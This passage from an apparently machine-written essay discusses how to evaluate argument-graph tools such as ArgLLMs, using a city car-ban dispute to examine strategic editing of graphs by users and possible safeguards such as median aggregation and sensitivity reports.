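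For disputes about values, a better measure of an audit is whether opponents agree on where they differ. After the audit, the cyclist and the shopkeeper would each name, without consulting the other, the argument, link or ranking they disagree on. If both name the ranking of clean air and trade, they have learned something useful even if neither changes sides. If the shopkeeper names the ranking and the cyclist names argument A, at least one of them has misunderstood the other.

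Opponents can agree on this and still be wrong, because both may miss an objection that affects neither of them, or choose the ranking because the program displays it prominently. A small graph has few places to disagree, so some matches will happen by chance. The measure also works best if both people accept the same graph. Bench-Capon assumes throughout that the two sides agree on which arguments to consider and which of them attack which others, but real opponents often don't.

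The fourth possibility is to test whether people are consistent across topics. If residents dismiss a survey of 40 shops as too small when it supports the ban, they should also dismiss an equally small survey that counts against it. Researchers could give people matched pairs of disputes in which the same flaw helps their own side in one dispute and the other side in the other. This seems worth testing because, in the experiment on natural and lab-produced water, people rated arguments differently even though the patterns of attack were identical.

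Apparent inconsistency between two disputes may have a good explanation, because no two disputes match in every respect. Someone could reasonably put clean air above trade near a school but do the reverse at a port. *From Contexts to Values* (2026) describes frameworks that allow for this by specifying which attacks between arguments succeed in each context. People can also be consistently careless, for example by ignoring every statistic, whichever side it helps.

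A related test is whether a correction carries over to a similar question. Carro and colleagues gave some participants a debate on one question, then asked them another on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% afterwards. The researchers describe this as evidence that the benefit transfers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.0), so it's better to treat the matter as open.

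Of the four measures, planted errors seem the best place to start, because they test whether people notice real faults. Agreement between opponents is the only one that deals directly with values. Predicting the effect of edits would be a useful check that people understood the graph at all, but a poor measure of success by itself, because it rewards the same skill that people need to manipulate a graph.

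### Editing the graph until it agrees

A user who dislikes a verdict can change the graph until the verdict changes. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, adding one supporting argument changes an ArgLLM's label from "false" to "true". With B withdrawn, the cyclist could reverse the verdict on the car ban in the same way, by adding the argument that the streets would be quieter. Under DF-QuAD, any base score above about 0.33 for this argument would raise C above 0.5.

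This may be a good correction, since quieter streets are a real benefit that the model left out. But the formula gives the same result if the cyclist invents a weak benefit to get it, and the contestability properties apply to both edits.

This can go wrong even when users are honest. The shopkeeper may examine B closely and lower its score for a sound reason, but never look for a similar weakness in A. The result could be one-sided even if every edit is defensible. The graph's calculated score would then match what the shopkeeper already believed, and they might hold that belief more confidently. The algorithm by Yin and colleagues for reaching a desired strength could make such edits automatically.

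People who share a graph can also edit it strategically. Suppose the council sets A's base score by averaging the scores of ten residents, all of whom think it should be 0.6. If one resident who wants the ban enters 0 instead, the average falls to 0.54. If opponents of the ban respond by entering 1, the final score will depend mostly on who was willing to exaggerate.

### Safeguards and their costs

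Nobody seems to have tested how well any safeguard prevents this in argument graphs, but several existing proposals could help.

The simplest safeguard is to record people's scores before they see the verdict, much as Rahman and colleagues recorded judges' answers before the debates. A program could then show the original scores beside the edited ones. This makes it harder for people to adjust a score just because they dislike the result. But it also prevents them from learning by moving a slider and watching the effect, which is one of the main attractions of these tools. And anyone who understands the arrows can still work out which scores to raise without seeing the verdict.

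A program could also require a reason and a source for every edit, so that other people could check them. This would take time, and it would favor people like lobbyists, who can supply ten references even for a bad edit, over people like night-shift workers, who may have no source for a good one.

A program could report how easily the verdict changes instead of restricting edits. With B withdrawn, the verdict against the ban reverses if S rises from 0.7 to just above 0.8, or if A falls from 0.8 to just below 0.7. A reader who knows this will be less impressed when someone produces the opposite verdict. In their evaluative AI paper, Yin and colleagues say that small changes to the evidence shouldn't cause large reversals in a ranking, but it isn't yet clear whether existing methods ensure this. A self-serving user would also learn from the report exactly which slider to move and how far.

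Corrections in ArgEval, the treatment system by Dejl and colleagues, carry over to other cases. The same design could discourage special pleading, because an edit made to win one dispute would also affect others. Suppose the city used one general graph for all street closures. A shopkeeper who lowered the score for evidence from comparable cities to defeat the car ban would also weaken the case for closing a street for a weekend market. A shopkeeper who also wants the market therefore has a reason to choose a score that seems fair in both cases, but someone who cares only about the car ban does not. A shared graph can also spread a sound local correction, such as a point about this city's trains, to places where it doesn't apply.

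To address strategic editing, Mirsky and colleagues mention strategy-proof mechanisms, rules under which people do best by reporting honestly if certain assumptions hold. A familiar example is using the median instead of the average. With the ten residents, one score of 0 would leave the median at 0.6. But under the median, honest reporting is best only if residents want the published score to be close to their own estimate. A resident who cares only about the verdict may still gain by lying, because if their honest score for A is above the median, reporting one below it can pull the median down.

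Another approach is to separate edits about facts from edits about values. Everyone would share one set of factual arguments, and anyone who wanted to change it would need evidence. Residents could rank or weight the values however they liked, and the program would show the result for each ranking. People could then state their priorities openly and would be less tempted to disguise them as doubts about the evidence. Somebody would still have to decide which arguments count as factual. The number of possible rankings also grows quickly, from two rankings for two values to 120 for five. And the council would get several verdicts instead of one, so it would itself have to choose between clean air and trade.
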